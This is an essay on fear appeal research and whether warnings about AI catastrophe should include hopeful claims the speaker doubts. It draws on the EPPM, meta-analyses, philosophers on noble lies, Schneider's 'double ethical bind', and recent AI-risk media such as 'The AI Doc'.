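# Fear appeals, efficacy and hopeful messages about AI catastrophe

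## What fear appeal research studies, and the question it raises about AI warnings

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing the harm that will follow if they ignore its recommendation. Examples include a cigarette packet with a picture of a diseased lung and a plea to quit, and a leaflet that describes death from tetanus and urges vaccination. Health agencies, political campaigns and advertisers all use fear appeals, and psychologists have run experiments on them since the early 1950s.

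Summaries of that work tend to reduce it to one rule, that a message should frighten people only if it also tells them about something effective they can do. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide from a consortium of American universities, gives the usual reasoning. People who know how to reduce a risk act to reduce it, while those who see no way to do so try to manage their fear instead, by denying the danger or distancing themselves from it emotionally. A frightening health message that leaves out the remedy can therefore backfire.

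Some people apply the rule to artificial intelligence. A number of AI researchers and campaigners think that advanced AI systems could escape human control and kill a very large number of people, perhaps everyone, and few messages are more frightening. If fear without a remedy backfires, these warnings should include hope. A hopeful speaker can easily follow that advice, but it is harder for one who thinks the available remedies will probably fail. Does the research give that speaker a good reason to make hopeful claims anyway? Answering this starts with the researchers' own terms, because "hope" can refer to several different claims.

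### The parts of a warning

Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, divide a fear appeal into a threat component and an action component. The threat component describes severity, which is how bad the harm would be, and susceptibility, which is how likely the harm is to strike the audience. Tetanus, for example, is severe because its bacteria make a toxin that locks the muscles in spasm, and the disease can kill. A reader's susceptibility to it depends on cuts, dirt and the date of the last booster. Writers can make readers feel more susceptible without adding new facts. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, describe a message telling women that one in fourteen of them will develop breast cancer. A version higher in susceptibility adds that the reader runs that risk too.

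The action component also has two parts. Response efficacy is whether the recommended action would reduce the danger, and for the tetanus vaccine it is very high. Self-efficacy is whether a person can carry out the action, which for the vaccine means getting to a clinic, paying for the visit and facing the needle. Each can be high while the other is low. In the 2021 textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*, Worthington imagines someone on an icy campus who is convinced that ice cleats prevent falls but doubts that he can afford them.

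Loss of control of advanced AI means that AI systems act against human interests and nobody can correct them or switch them off. Its severity ranges up to the death of everyone. Susceptibility is the chance that it happens and affects the audience, which for a worldwide catastrophe is close to the chance that it happens at all. If a message recommends a law that bars companies from releasing the most powerful systems until independent inspectors judge them safe, response efficacy is whether that law would lower the danger. Readers can act on the message by writing to a legislator, which almost anyone can do, so self-efficacy is high.

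That account leaves out collective efficacy, which is whether a group acting together can bring about the result. One letter protects nobody by itself, so the result depends on whether enough voters, legislators and governments can get the law passed and enforced. Tetanus vaccination doesn't require collective action, because tetanus does not spread from person to person and the vaccine protects whoever takes it, whatever the neighbours do. A hopeful statement about AI may therefore mean that you can write the letter, that enough letters will produce the law, or that the law will work, and good evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

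Researchers in this field also distinguish threat, which is a property of the message, from fear, which a person may or may not feel on reading it. Shen and Dillard cite a study of public service announcements about HIV and AIDS in which only two thirds of the fear appeals produced any fear, and nearly all of them changed at least two emotions. Only 71 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues gathered came with a direct measure of fear. In research reports, "high fear" usually describes a message's wording rather than how afraid people felt.

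### From dental hygiene to the EPPM

Fear appeal research began with an experiment on dental hygiene, reported in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications* (Janis and Feshbach, 1953). Janis and Feshbach assigned 200 Connecticut high-school students to a control group or to one of three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on the subject. All three gave the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice on brushing. The strong version emphasized pain, disease and damage to the body; the moderate version described these dangers in a factual tone; the minimal version rarely mentioned them. The students filled in questionnaires a week before the lecture, immediately after it and a week later.

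Students learned the facts equally well from every version. The minimal version changed how they looked after their teeth the most, while the strong version produced no significant change. Students who had heard the minimal version were also the most resistant to arguments against the lecture a week later. Janis and Feshbach suggested that a strong appeal leaves people in a state of tension that the reassuring advice does not fully relieve, so they start to ignore the danger or play it down. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment did not test it. Nor did it test what happens when a message leaves out the advice, because every lecture included it.

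Their explanation drew on the drive model, which treats fear as something like thirst. A frightened person looks for relief and learns to repeat whatever brings it. The person adopts the advice if following it relieves the fear, but turns to denial or avoids the message if the fear stays or grows.

Other experiments soon suggested the opposite. Chu (1966), in *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, counted how many of 1,204 schoolchildren wanted to take a drug against roundworms after hearing talks about the danger. More children wanted the drug when the talk described the harm as greater or more likely, or the drug as more effective. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and behavior*, tested messages about tetanus. More frightening messages improved people's opinion of the vaccine and strengthened their intentions to get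 it, but did not change how many got the shot. A specific plan for getting the shot increased that number, though only among people whom the message had frightened to some degree. This result matters for AI warnings because telling people how to act is different from telling them that the action will succeed. People who received the plan learned how to get a shot, and they may well have trusted the vaccine already.

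By 1984, when Boster and Mongeau described the experimental record as paradoxical in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, theorists had been trying for some time to explain why more fear raised compliance in some studies and lowered it in others. The psychologist Howard Leventhal proposed in 1970 that a frightening message sets off two parallel processes. In danger control, the person thinks about the danger and what to do about it. Fear control is the person's attempt to feel less afraid, for instance by avoiding the subject. The two processes can interfere with each other, and the message persuades when danger control prevails. Leventhal did not specify in advance which would prevail, and this limited how much his account could predict.

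Ronald Rogers moved the weight from emotion to judgement. His protection motivation theory of 1975, as Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory* sets it out, has a person judge how severe the event would be, how probable it is and how well the recommended response would work. The three judgements combine by multiplication:

motivation to protect oneself = severity × probability × response efficacy

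If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero, so someone who thinks a vaccine is useless has no motive to get it, however terrible the disease. In 1983 Rogers added self-efficacy, the costs of acting and the rewards of not acting, and the revised theory let researchers test each factor separately instead of multiplying them. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, tested the addition of self-efficacy on 153 undergraduate smokers. The students read made-up essays that varied the probability and seriousness of smoking-related disease, the benefit of quitting, and the reader's ability to quit. Intentions to stop rose when the essay described disease as more probable or quitting as more effective, and the results supported self-efficacy as a fourth factor.

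Under Rogers's original formula, a frightening message that offers no believable remedy achieves nothing, but it leaves the audience no worse off. The idea that such a message does damage comes from the next theory.

### How the EPPM works

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, combined these earlier theories into the extended parallel process model (EPPM). She stated its core in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) and laid out the steps more fully in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

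The person first appraises the threat. If it seems trivial or somebody else's problem, the process stops and the message has no effect. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American authorities announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and the problem was easy to fix, so efficacy should have been high, but the public hardly responded, because people underrated the danger and assumed their own homes were better than average. An AI warning can fail in the same way. A reader who regards loss of control as science fiction will not consider whether regulation would prevent it, so adding hope to the message will have no effect.

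If the threat seems serious and close, the person then judges efficacy, which means whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. If the message gives no information on either point, according to Witte, people rely on past experience and existing beliefs.

A person's response depends on how the two appraisals compare. Someone who believes she is at risk of skin cancer and sunscreen will protect her goes into danger control and puts on sunscreen. Someone who believes it is too late for sunscreen to help goes into fear control. He may stop thinking about the subject (defensive avoidance), decide that the message exaggerates (minimisation), or get angry at what feels like manipulation (reactance). Perceived threat determines how strong the response is, and perceived efficacy determines whether it is danger control or fear control.

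Witte's list of fear control responses includes angry protest by people who live next to a nuclear reactor, which she classes as reactance, alongside ignoring the reactor and denying that it could fail. This classification looks wrong for a danger that only governments can reduce, since protest is one way citizens get governments to act, though it may be fair for a danger that one person can avert alone. A researcher who applied the scheme to AI unchanged might record a march for regulation as a failure of the warning.

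Witte's critical point, where perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy, is the part of the model that matters most for the dispute about hope. If a speaker makes a message steadily more frightening and changes nothing else, listeners with very high perceived efficacy keep acting more, because they always feel able to deal with the danger. Listeners with very low perceived efficacy pass the critical point almost at once and reject the message. Those in between respond well at first, because a bigger threat gives them more reason to act, but once the threat seems larger than anything they can do about it, they switch from managing the danger to managing their fear.

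Past the critical point, extra fear makes things worse for two reasons. The strength of the response depends on the threat, so a greater threat now increases denial or avoidance. Fear control and danger control also interfere with each other. In Witte's example, a person who is busy denying the danger of AIDS is not asking a partner to use a condom. The model's remedy is to raise perceived efficacy. For an audience already in fear control, Witte advises messages that focus on how well the recommended response works, because these people are already frightened enough.

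She also tried to put a number on the balance. Her "discriminating value" takes a person's answers to a questionnaire, standardises them, and subtracts threat from efficacy:

discriminating value = z(perceived efficacy) − z(perceived threat)

Here z means the distance from the sample's average, measured in standard deviations. A positive value predicts danger control and a negative value predicts fear control. Witte's example skips the standardising and adds up raw answers on seven-point scales. Someone who scores 6, 5, 7 and 4 on threat has a total of 22. If the same person scores 2, 1, 3 and 1 on efficacy, a total of 7, the value is 7 − 22 = −15 and the model predicts avoidance. If the efficacy answers rise to 6, 5, 7 and 5 while the threat score stays the same, the value becomes +1.

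The formula can rank people within a sample, but it cannot locate the point at which a given audience gives up. Because z compares each person with the rest of the sample, the values always average zero. Even if everyone is in despair, some people will have positive values as long as their answers differ. Witte rightly presented her two tests of the formula as preliminary. In the smaller one, 40 students read a message about AIDS prevention. Those with positive values had more favourable attitudes towards condoms, but the difference in their intentions to use them was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison also does not show cause, because the students' own answers determined which group they were in.

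Shen and Dillard argue that the idea of a critical point concerns how one person responds as fear rises, whereas nearly all the experiments compare different people, each measured after one message. Finding that the most frightened readers are also the most persuaded does not show how any one of them would respond to a more frightening message. When they reanalysed data on a message about flu vaccination, they found that a rise in fear followed by a fall predicted persuasion, which fits the old drive model rather well.

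Witte sorted hazards using the psychologist Paul Slovic's work on how laypeople see risk. She placed those that people find both dreadful and poorly understood, such as fallout from nuclear weapons, among the cases of high threat and low efficacy, though she acknowledged that Slovic's ratings didn't match her own terms perfectly. Loss of control of AI is not on her list, but it resembles the hazards that are. If that resemblance matters, bare warnings about AI will probably push many people into fear control. This is a guess until someone measures how much efficacy people already perceive.

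### What the message states, what people believe, and what is true

An efficacy statement is a claim in a message that a remedy works, such as "the tetanus vaccine works" or "regulation can keep AI under control". Perceived efficacy is what the audience, after reading the message, believes about whether the remedy works. Actual effectiveness is whether it does work. Writers on fear appeals often use "efficacy" for all three, which leads to mistakes in arguments about hope.

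The EPPM is a theory about perceived efficacy, so a message without an efficacy statement can still work if the audience already trusts the vaccine. According to the model, telling people that they can stop AI companies does nothing if they don't believe it. Worthington lists ways to make efficacy statements more convincing, such as citing cases where the action worked before or other people who have managed it. Such examples are easier to find for vaccines than for a danger that nobody has yet averted.

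The model does not consider whether a remedy actually works. People who firmly believe in a useless remedy go into danger control just as people with a good one do. They act, and an experimenter who measures intentions records a success, but the danger is as large as before. This doesn't matter when the remedy is a proven vaccine, because the belief that motivates people is true, but it matters a great deal when nobody knows whether the remedy works.

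Reassuring people that a danger is small is different from telling them that something can be done about it. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, European authorities tried to calm the public by insisting that their own reactors were safe. That message lowers the perceived threat but offers no efficacy. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations, in which on average 11 per cent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40 per cent about measures to protect the public, and 43 per cent about measures to prevent accidents and about the effects of exposure. "It probably won't happen" and "we can stop it from happening" both sound hopeful, but only the second is an efficacy statement, and that is the kind of hope people mean when they cite this research in favour of it.

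### Effect sizes and meta-analyses

Researchers measure attitudes, intentions and behaviour on different scales, so they need a common unit to compare results. They usually use the effect size d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose one group reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus, another reads a bland one, and everyone then rates their intention to get vaccinated from 1 to 7. If the first group averages 4.8, the second averages 4.4 and the standard deviation is 1.4, d is 0.4 divided by 1.4, or 0.29. A d of zero would mean that the averages were the same, and a negative d would mean that the frightening leaflet had backfired, with its readers less willing to get vaccinated than those who read the bland one.

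A meta-analysis pools many such results. The analysts search for every study that meets rules fixed beforehand, calculate an effect size for each, and average them, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants, and found an average d of 0.29 in favour of fear appeals on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a fear appeal would score higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect is real but modest, and because it is an average across very different studies, a single message may do much better or worse.

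Analysts can also test whether effects are larger in certain types of study, such as those whose messages contained an efficacy statement. This comparison helps assess both the strong and weak forms of the rule that warnings need hope. According to the strong efficacy hypothesis, fear appeals without efficacy statements backfire. According to the weak one, they work less well, or not at all, but do no harm. Tannenbaum and colleagues found support only for the weak form. A speaker with no efficacy statement to offer would do better to keep quiet if the strong hypothesis were true, but under the weak one would only lose some persuasive force.

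The EPPM also predicts an interaction, meaning that the effect of threat should depend on the level of efficacy. This is a more demanding prediction than that threat and efficacy each help. Shen and Dillard read the earlier meta-analyses as showing the separate benefits but no interaction. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, did find an interaction in the six studies that met their stricter rules.

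### Four versions of one warning

Suppose a speaker opens a warning about AI this way: "Companies are building AI systems more capable than any person. These systems could escape human control and kill most people on Earth, you and your family among them." The speaker can stop there or continue in several ways.

| Version | What the speaker adds | What the speaker thinks of the hopeful claim |
|---|---|---|
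| Threat only | Nothing | Makes no such claim |
| Threat with instructions | "Write to your representative this week and ask for a law that bars the release of these systems until independent inspectors judge them safe." | Makes no such claim |
| Threat with a believed hopeful claim | The same instructions, then: "If enough of us write, lawmakers will pass this law, and it will keep AI under control." | The evidence supports it |
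| Threat with a doubted hopeful claim | The same instructions and the same hopeful sentence | The evidence does not support it |

The instructions set out what to do, as the specific plan did in the tetanus experiment, and they bear on self-efficacy because writing a letter is easy. They include no claim that the letter will achieve anything. Many readers will assume that it might, since people seldom recommend what they think is pointless. A speaker who considered the law worthless would therefore mislead them by recommending it, but one who thinks the law is worth trying, without expecting it to succeed, can honestly give these instructions.

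The first half of the hopeful sentence asserts collective efficacy, and the second half asserts response efficacy. An efficacy claim counts as unsupported when the speaker does not believe the evidence supports it. If a sincere optimist and a private pessimist read out the same script, only the pessimist makes an unsupported claim, even if the law later turns out to work.

The believed and doubted versions have the same wording, so an experiment that measures people's intentions ten minutes after they read the text will get the same result from both. Such an experiment can test whether the hopeful sentence adds anything to the instructions, but not what happens if the audience later learns that the speaker never believed it, or if people put their effort into a law that fails. Those who would allow the doubted version argue that the extra action it produces is worth these risks. Their argument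 succeeds only if the hopeful sentence prompts more action than the instructions alone, and more than the hopeful things the speaker does believe. Someone who doubts that the law will keep AI under control may still think it would improve the odds, and "this law would make a disaster less likely" is also an efficacy statement.

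## The case for hopeful claims that the speaker doubts

Suppose a campaigner expects regulation to fail but tells an audience that a new law will keep AI under control, because she thinks they will do nothing otherwise. No published work appears to defend her choice outright, for either AI or climate change. But philosophers have defended useful falsehoods in general, and advice on frightening messages recommends hope without addressing whether the speaker has to believe it. The following five-step argument is reconstructed from these sources and the fear appeal research, and nobody named below is on record as holding all of it.

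1. Warnings that describe a threat without an efficacy statement fail to move people, or backfire.
2. This holds for collective catastrophes, including one caused by AI.
3. An unsupported efficacy claim moves people as well as a supported one does, and the good done by the extra action outweighs the cost of deceiving them.
4. No hopeful claim that the speaker believes would do as well.
5. So the speaker may make the unsupported claim.

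Later sections test the first four steps against the evidence. The fifth follows from them only if good results can justify deception, which is a moral claim that needs its own defence.

The argument does not depend on the strong efficacy hypothesis. If a bare warning merely has no effect, the danger remains, and the campaigner still has a reason to add whatever would get people to act. The argument is also not obviously weaker for AI than for tetanus. A defender can say that people feel more helpless about a danger they cannot avert alone, and so need the hope more. The first half of step 3 also seems to hold at the moment of speaking, because the wording is the same whether or not the speaker doubts the claim.

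The second half of step 3 depends on a comparison of gains and costs, and the stakes in AI make the gains look enormous. A defender might estimate them like this:

expected lives saved = lives at stake × cut in risk if the law passes × extra chance that it passes

In an example with invented numbers, eight billion lives are at stake, and the campaigner thinks the law would lower the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point. She also thinks that promising the law will work, instead of saying what she believes, raises its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. By her estimates, the promise would save an expected 80,000 lives (8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001), and few ordinary lies could do nearly as much good.

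The same formula limits who can use the argument. A campaigner who thinks the law is worthless has to enter zero for the cut in risk, which makes the whole product zero. The argument therefore only helps someone who gives the remedy some chance of working, and she can already say truthfully that the law would improve the odds. The exaggeration has to help the law more than that true statement would, which makes step 4 much more important than it first looks. If exposure of the lie lowered the law's chances by the same tenth of a point, the answer would be minus 80,000.

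A defender could also argue that some beliefs about what a group can do help make themselves true. This argument applies to collective dangers but hardly at all to tetanus. William James gave an example in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*. A few robbers can loot a whole train of brave passengers because each passenger fears that nobody will back him up if he resists. If they all believed that the whole carriage would rise together, they would rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. A passenger who says "Everyone will stand up with you" might have no evidence for the claim, but it could become true because the others believe it.

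James defended a person's right to adopt such a belief, which is different from urging it on others while doubting it. His example also covers only part of what the campaigner says. Confidence may help produce enough letters to pass a law, because the confident people are the ones who write them. Whether the law then keeps AI under control depends on the AI systems, the companies and the inspectors, not on the voters' faith in it.

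### Plato and the utilitarians

The best-known defence of deceiving the public for its own good is in Plato's *Republic* (414b–415d). Socrates is designing an ideal city and wants a single noble lie that would persuade even the rulers, or failing that everybody else. The citizens are to believe that their upbringing was a dream and that they were actually formed under the ground. The earth is therefore their mother, and they must defend it and treat one another as brothers and sisters. The god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers who assist them, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Parents usually have children of their own metal, but a bronze couple may have a golden child, whom the city must promote. The story also includes an oracle's threat that the city will fall if someone of iron or bronze ever guards it.

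Glaucon doubts that the first generation would believe the story, though their descendants might. Socrates answers that even this would make people care more for the city and for each other. He judges the story by the effects of believing it, just as the campaigner judges her sentence about the law.

But Plato would not have let her say it. Earlier in the same book (389b–c), Socrates compares falsehood to a drug that only doctors should handle. He says rulers may lie for the good of the city, but a private citizen who lies to them does at least as much wrong as a patient who lies to his doctor. Someone who campaigns for an AI law is a private citizen, and legislators are among the people she hopes to persuade.

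The utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's happiness, give her more support. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), treats truthfulness as a very important rule with a few exceptions. One exception is hiding bad news from a dangerously ill person when this would spare someone great and undeserved harm and the news can be hidden only by denying it. That last condition is close to step 4. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought that anyone who ever allows deception out of kindness can decide when it is right only by weighing the gain from each deception against the damage that every lie does to people's trust in one another. This is the comparison in step 3.

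Doctors once routinely acted on this reasoning. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, cites a 1961 survey in which 90 per cent of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, and others felt that treatment was futile. Moore calls the fear of suicide unsubstantiated. If he is right, many of these doctors overestimated the good their silence did, and a campaigner could easily make the same mistake when estimating the benefit of her own exaggeration.

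Sidgwick also accepted that an act may be right only as long as it stays secret, and that people who believe this should mostly keep it to themselves. This may be one reason why it is hard to find open defences of making hopeful claims that the speaker doubts. A campaigner who published the argument for making such claims would give her audience grounds to discount every hopeful thing she said afterwards. Another possible reason is that hardly anyone believes the argument.

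### What Stephen John claims

The modern work that seems closest to a defence of such claims is a paper in the philosophy of science, Stephen John's *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018). It uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. His reasons matter, though a reader who wants to justify campaigners making claims they doubt could easily stop at his conclusion.

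John begins with how laypeople learn from experts. As Figdor (2023) explains in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, laypeople rely on the assumptions that a claim which meets scientific standards deserves acceptance, and that scientific institutions work well enough for the claims they announce to meet those standards. Neither assumption depends on what the speaker privately thinks. So a scientist who speaks for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change can properly report its consensus while disagreeing with it. Conversely, a scientist convinced by unreviewed data should not announce the result, however sincerely she believes it.

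John's case against openness rests on the public's mistaken picture of how science works. In 2009 somebody released emails between climate scientists containing phrases such as "hide the decline". Outsiders took these phrases as signs of fraud, though Moore notes that closer inspection found little out of the ordinary. John concludes that showing people how scientists work can destroy trust that the scientists deserved.

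Honesty about uncertainty can backfire in a similar way. Audiences may take an admission of doubt as a sign of incompetence, and politicians may use it as a reason to wait. John therefore allows scientists to give a more precise figure than they can justify if doing so leads the audience to accept something it has good reason to believe. He calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. Figdor reports that he concedes honesty should be the default.

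Moore says the practice is common. His example, taken from the economist Dani Rodrik, is that economists debate the mixed effects of trade agreements among themselves but drop the caveats in public. Rodrik says his colleagues are afraid of giving ammunition to "the barbarians", meaning people who do not understand the gains from trade.

Part of this helps the campaigner. If people take doubt as a sign of incompetence, then "this law would make a disaster less likely" may persuade fewer of them than "this law will work", which is step 4. But John's argument does not justify her using the stronger sentence. Well-leading means dishonestly leading people to a belief that the evidence supports, and she thinks the evidence does not support the belief she is promoting.

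John calls what the campaigner is doing "wishful speaking" and forbids it. A scientist engages in wishful speaking when she makes a claim because good would come of people believing it, even though the evidence does not establish it. In his example, an epidemiologist knows that the evidence falls short of showing a vaccine to be safe, but she says it is safe anyway, because more children will be protected if parents believe her. The campaigner's case is almost the same, except that it concerns a law instead of a vaccine.

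*The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* (Kelsall) counts John among the "epistemic paternalists", who think experts may manage what the public believes for its own benefit. It reads him as permitting lies that sustain trust in science. That reading is fair to what John says about false precision, but it does not extend to claims that lack good evidence. John's view would help a pessimist in one situation, where an expert panel has examined a law by its normal standards and found that it would work. The panel's spokesperson could then say the law would work despite her private doubts, because she would be reporting the panel's finding.

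*Lying increases trust in science* is more relevant to the empirical half of the argument. It argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, so the best way to increase public trust at present is to lie. It treats this as a problem and recommends teaching people that science is fallible so that bad news no longer shocks them. Evidently, someone can accept that a falsehood would work and still refuse to recommend it.

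### Schneider's double ethical bind

The statement that people in the climate debate most often cite as a defence of exaggeration comes from Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University. He made it to the writer Jonathan Schell, whose article "Our fragile earth" appeared in *Discover* in October 1989, according to the reference in Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005).

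Schneider (1996) reprinted the whole passage in the newsletter of the American Physical Society. He said that he and his colleagues, as scientists, promise to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts", but are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. To do that, they need broad public support, which requires a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he said, and make little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula can solve. Each scientist has to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

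Critics began to quote parts of this almost at once. In an early reply to a version in the *Detroit News*, reproduced by the Swedish climate blog Uppsalainitiativet (2014), Schneider said he had never believed that ends justify means or that a good cause excuses abandoning the truth. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the Physical Society's newsletter, misquoted him as saying that "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". This was the plainest endorsement of stretching the truth in the whole dispute, but Schneider had never said it. Simon told the editor so once the issue was in print. Schneider complained that even Simon's corrected version was cut to mislead, and that his critics nearly always left out both the final sentence and the words "double ethical bind". A later post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics likewise quotes only the middle of the passage, changes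 "we have to" into what scientists "should" do, and objects to the result as a recommendation to distort.

The full passage can still be read in more than one way. The first commenter under the Crooked Timber post saw no substantial difference between it and the cut quotation. "We have to" can be advice or a complaint about what the media demand, and Schneider said he meant it as a complaint. No interview has time for every caveat or plausible threat, so he suggested using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short statements with articles and books that explain the doubts in full. Both methods let speakers be brief without asserting anything they disbelieve.

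Schneider also described pressure to sound more alarming, while the fear appeal research seems to push a speaker on AI towards sounding more hopeful. A speaker who responds to both pressures could overstate the danger and the remedy in the same speech.

### "The AI Doc" and hope as a choice

Advice to pair fear with hope usually doesn't address the speaker's beliefs. The EPPM, for instance, concerns only what the audience believes.

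The most prominent recent attempt to combine the two for a mass audience is the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, which opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks researchers, critics and the heads of AI companies whether he should bring a child into this world. The first interviewees explain how advanced AI might kill everyone. AI enthusiasts then promise medical miracles and an easier life. After more interviews, including those with the company heads, the film appears to end on hopeful images of babies, but it continues with a call for viewers to phone their representatives and press for an international treaty.

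In *Movie Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz admires the film but bluntly criticizes the part with the enthusiasts. Roher openly asks whether he can convince himself that things will work out, and Mowshowitz describes what follows as "a quest to stop freaking out, regardless of the underlying truth". Like the campaigner, Roher wants hope before he has evidence for it, but he is trying to persuade himself, and he does it on camera.

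Nothing he has said in public suggests that he doubts the hope he ended up with. In Toronto Life's *Model Citizen* (2026), he says apocaloptimism "isn't naïve" and describes it as a discipline of acknowledging awe and anxiety at once. In Hershberg's interview, *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, he recalls his wife's line in the film that the world is always both ending and beginning, and adds, "I choose to believe that." Choosing a belief may be a poor way to find out what is true, but it differs from telling others something one doubts. Mowshowitz thinks the film works only because it is genuine.

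One review, the Los Angeles Times' *AI is crucial for us to understand* (2026), complains that the film treats viewers like children, and suggests that Roher may think a gullible public needs a kindly reminder that "we're the change we need to be". The review offers no evidence for this guess about his motives. Even if the guess is right, Roher would be simplifying his message, and he could still believe it completely.

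The film's call to action continues on *The AI Doc*, a web page from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group whose co-founders appear in the film. The page addresses viewers who are asking "what now?" and offers them a discussion guide, a list of seven principles for AI policy and design, and a movement to join, which it describes as "how ordinary people get a seat at the table". In this report's terms, the guide and the list are mostly instructions, and the "seat at the table" line is a claim of collective efficacy.

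Such claims don't convince everyone who hears them. Nonfics' reviewer liked *The AI Doc* but remained cynical, doubting that humanity would follow its call to action. In response to the ending, the economist Tyler Cowen said that the national security establishment will keep making the final decisions. Mowshowitz retorts, "not with that attitude", which is James's point about the train, that people who assume they have no influence will not try to use any.

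The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its extreme pessimism, also responded to the film. By Mowshowitz's account, MIRI said in its published answers that AI will kill everyone if companies keep building it and that current safety techniques will not prevent this, and it called for an international treaty. MIRI has given up on the remedy that most AI companies rely on but still recommends another, so even a speaker this pessimistic may have something to offer an audience besides a claim she doubts.

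## The case for claiming only what the speaker believes

A speaker who refuses to make hopeful claims about AI that she doubts can respond to the fear appeal research in two ways. She can accept that an audience needs some reason to think action will help, and look for a true one. Or she can state her forecast honestly and offer hope only if the forecast contains some. These approaches differ in how much of her forecast she may leave out.

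### Hope that a pessimist can state truthfully

A conditional efficacy statement describes what a remedy would do if people adopted it. For example, a speaker might say, "If governments signed a treaty to halt the training of more powerful AI systems, the risk would fall." The speaker is comparing the chance of catastrophe with and without the treaty, and makes no claim about how likely the treaty is.

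Suppose a speaker puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent without a treaty and 20 per cent with one, and gives the treaty a 5 per cent chance of coming about. These numbers are invented. Her overall forecast is:

chance of catastrophe = 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%

She can truthfully say that the treaty would cut the risk by three quarters, even though she expects the catastrophe to happen.

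But listeners may infer more than she said. People usually mention remedies they think are within reach, so an audience that hears only "three quarters" may take her for an optimist. *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer, 2014) discusses a case in which careful scientists risked a similar misunderstanding. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists could not estimate it well enough. The panel disclosed the omission, but a reader who remembered only the range could easily underestimate the danger.

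Keohane and his co-authors propose five principles for such cases: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They accept that some of these will conflict and that scientists may have to trade them off. By these principles, "three quarters" is honest and precise, but it omits the number the listener most needs, which is the treaty's chance of success. The speaker could add, "I give the treaty about one chance in twenty, and I could easily be wrong." That makes the sentence less rousing, and experiments could measure by how much.

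A speaker can also support an action without agreeing with everyone else who supports it. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about AI, carries an endorsement from Jack Shanahan, a retired American general and the first director of the Defense Department's Joint AI Center. On the page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he says he is sceptical that the current course of AI will lead to extinction, allows that this may be a failure of his imagination, and still calls for prudent steps against the worst outcomes. Because he states his doubts, his endorsement doesn't mislead readers about his forecast.

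Another honest option is to use less fear, since fear creates the need for hope. Hastings, Stead and Webb (2004), in *Fear appeals in social marketing*, criticise public-good campaigns that rely on fear. They point out that most of the evidence for strong fear comes from laboratories, where researchers make people (often students) look at the message and measure the effects soon afterwards. The few evaluations of real campaigns usually found weaker effects and some unintended harm. Their ethical worries include lasting anxiety among the people most at risk, complacency among those whom a campaign does not target, and a wider gap between better-off people, who tend to respond, and poorer and less educated people, who tend not to. They suggest rewarding good behaviour, using humour and, for young people, irony.

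Warnings about AI catastrophe are less likely than warnings about smoking to cause complacency, because they target everyone, but more likely to cause anxiety. Smokers can end the worry by quitting, while individuals can't remove a danger that companies and governments control. False hope could be defended as sparing people this distress, but campaigners can offer true encouragement instead. If last month's letters won a committee hearing, reporting this rewards the people who wrote them and gives everyone else real evidence that writing letters can work.

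### A grim book with a hopeful last chapter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their central claim is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. On the book's website, *Resources for Chapter 13* describes a long worldwide ban on advanced AI development as "the only real path forward". Chapter 14 then discusses whether it is too late to change course and what a reader can do to help. In fear-appeal terms, these are questions about collective efficacy and self-efficacy.

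A ban on building superintelligence that held everywhere would remove the danger for as long as it held. Response efficacy is therefore high almost by definition, although Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a ban would only buy a finite amount of time. Governments might not agree to a ban or enforce it, but an author can be very pessimistic about that and still sincerely say that a ban would work.

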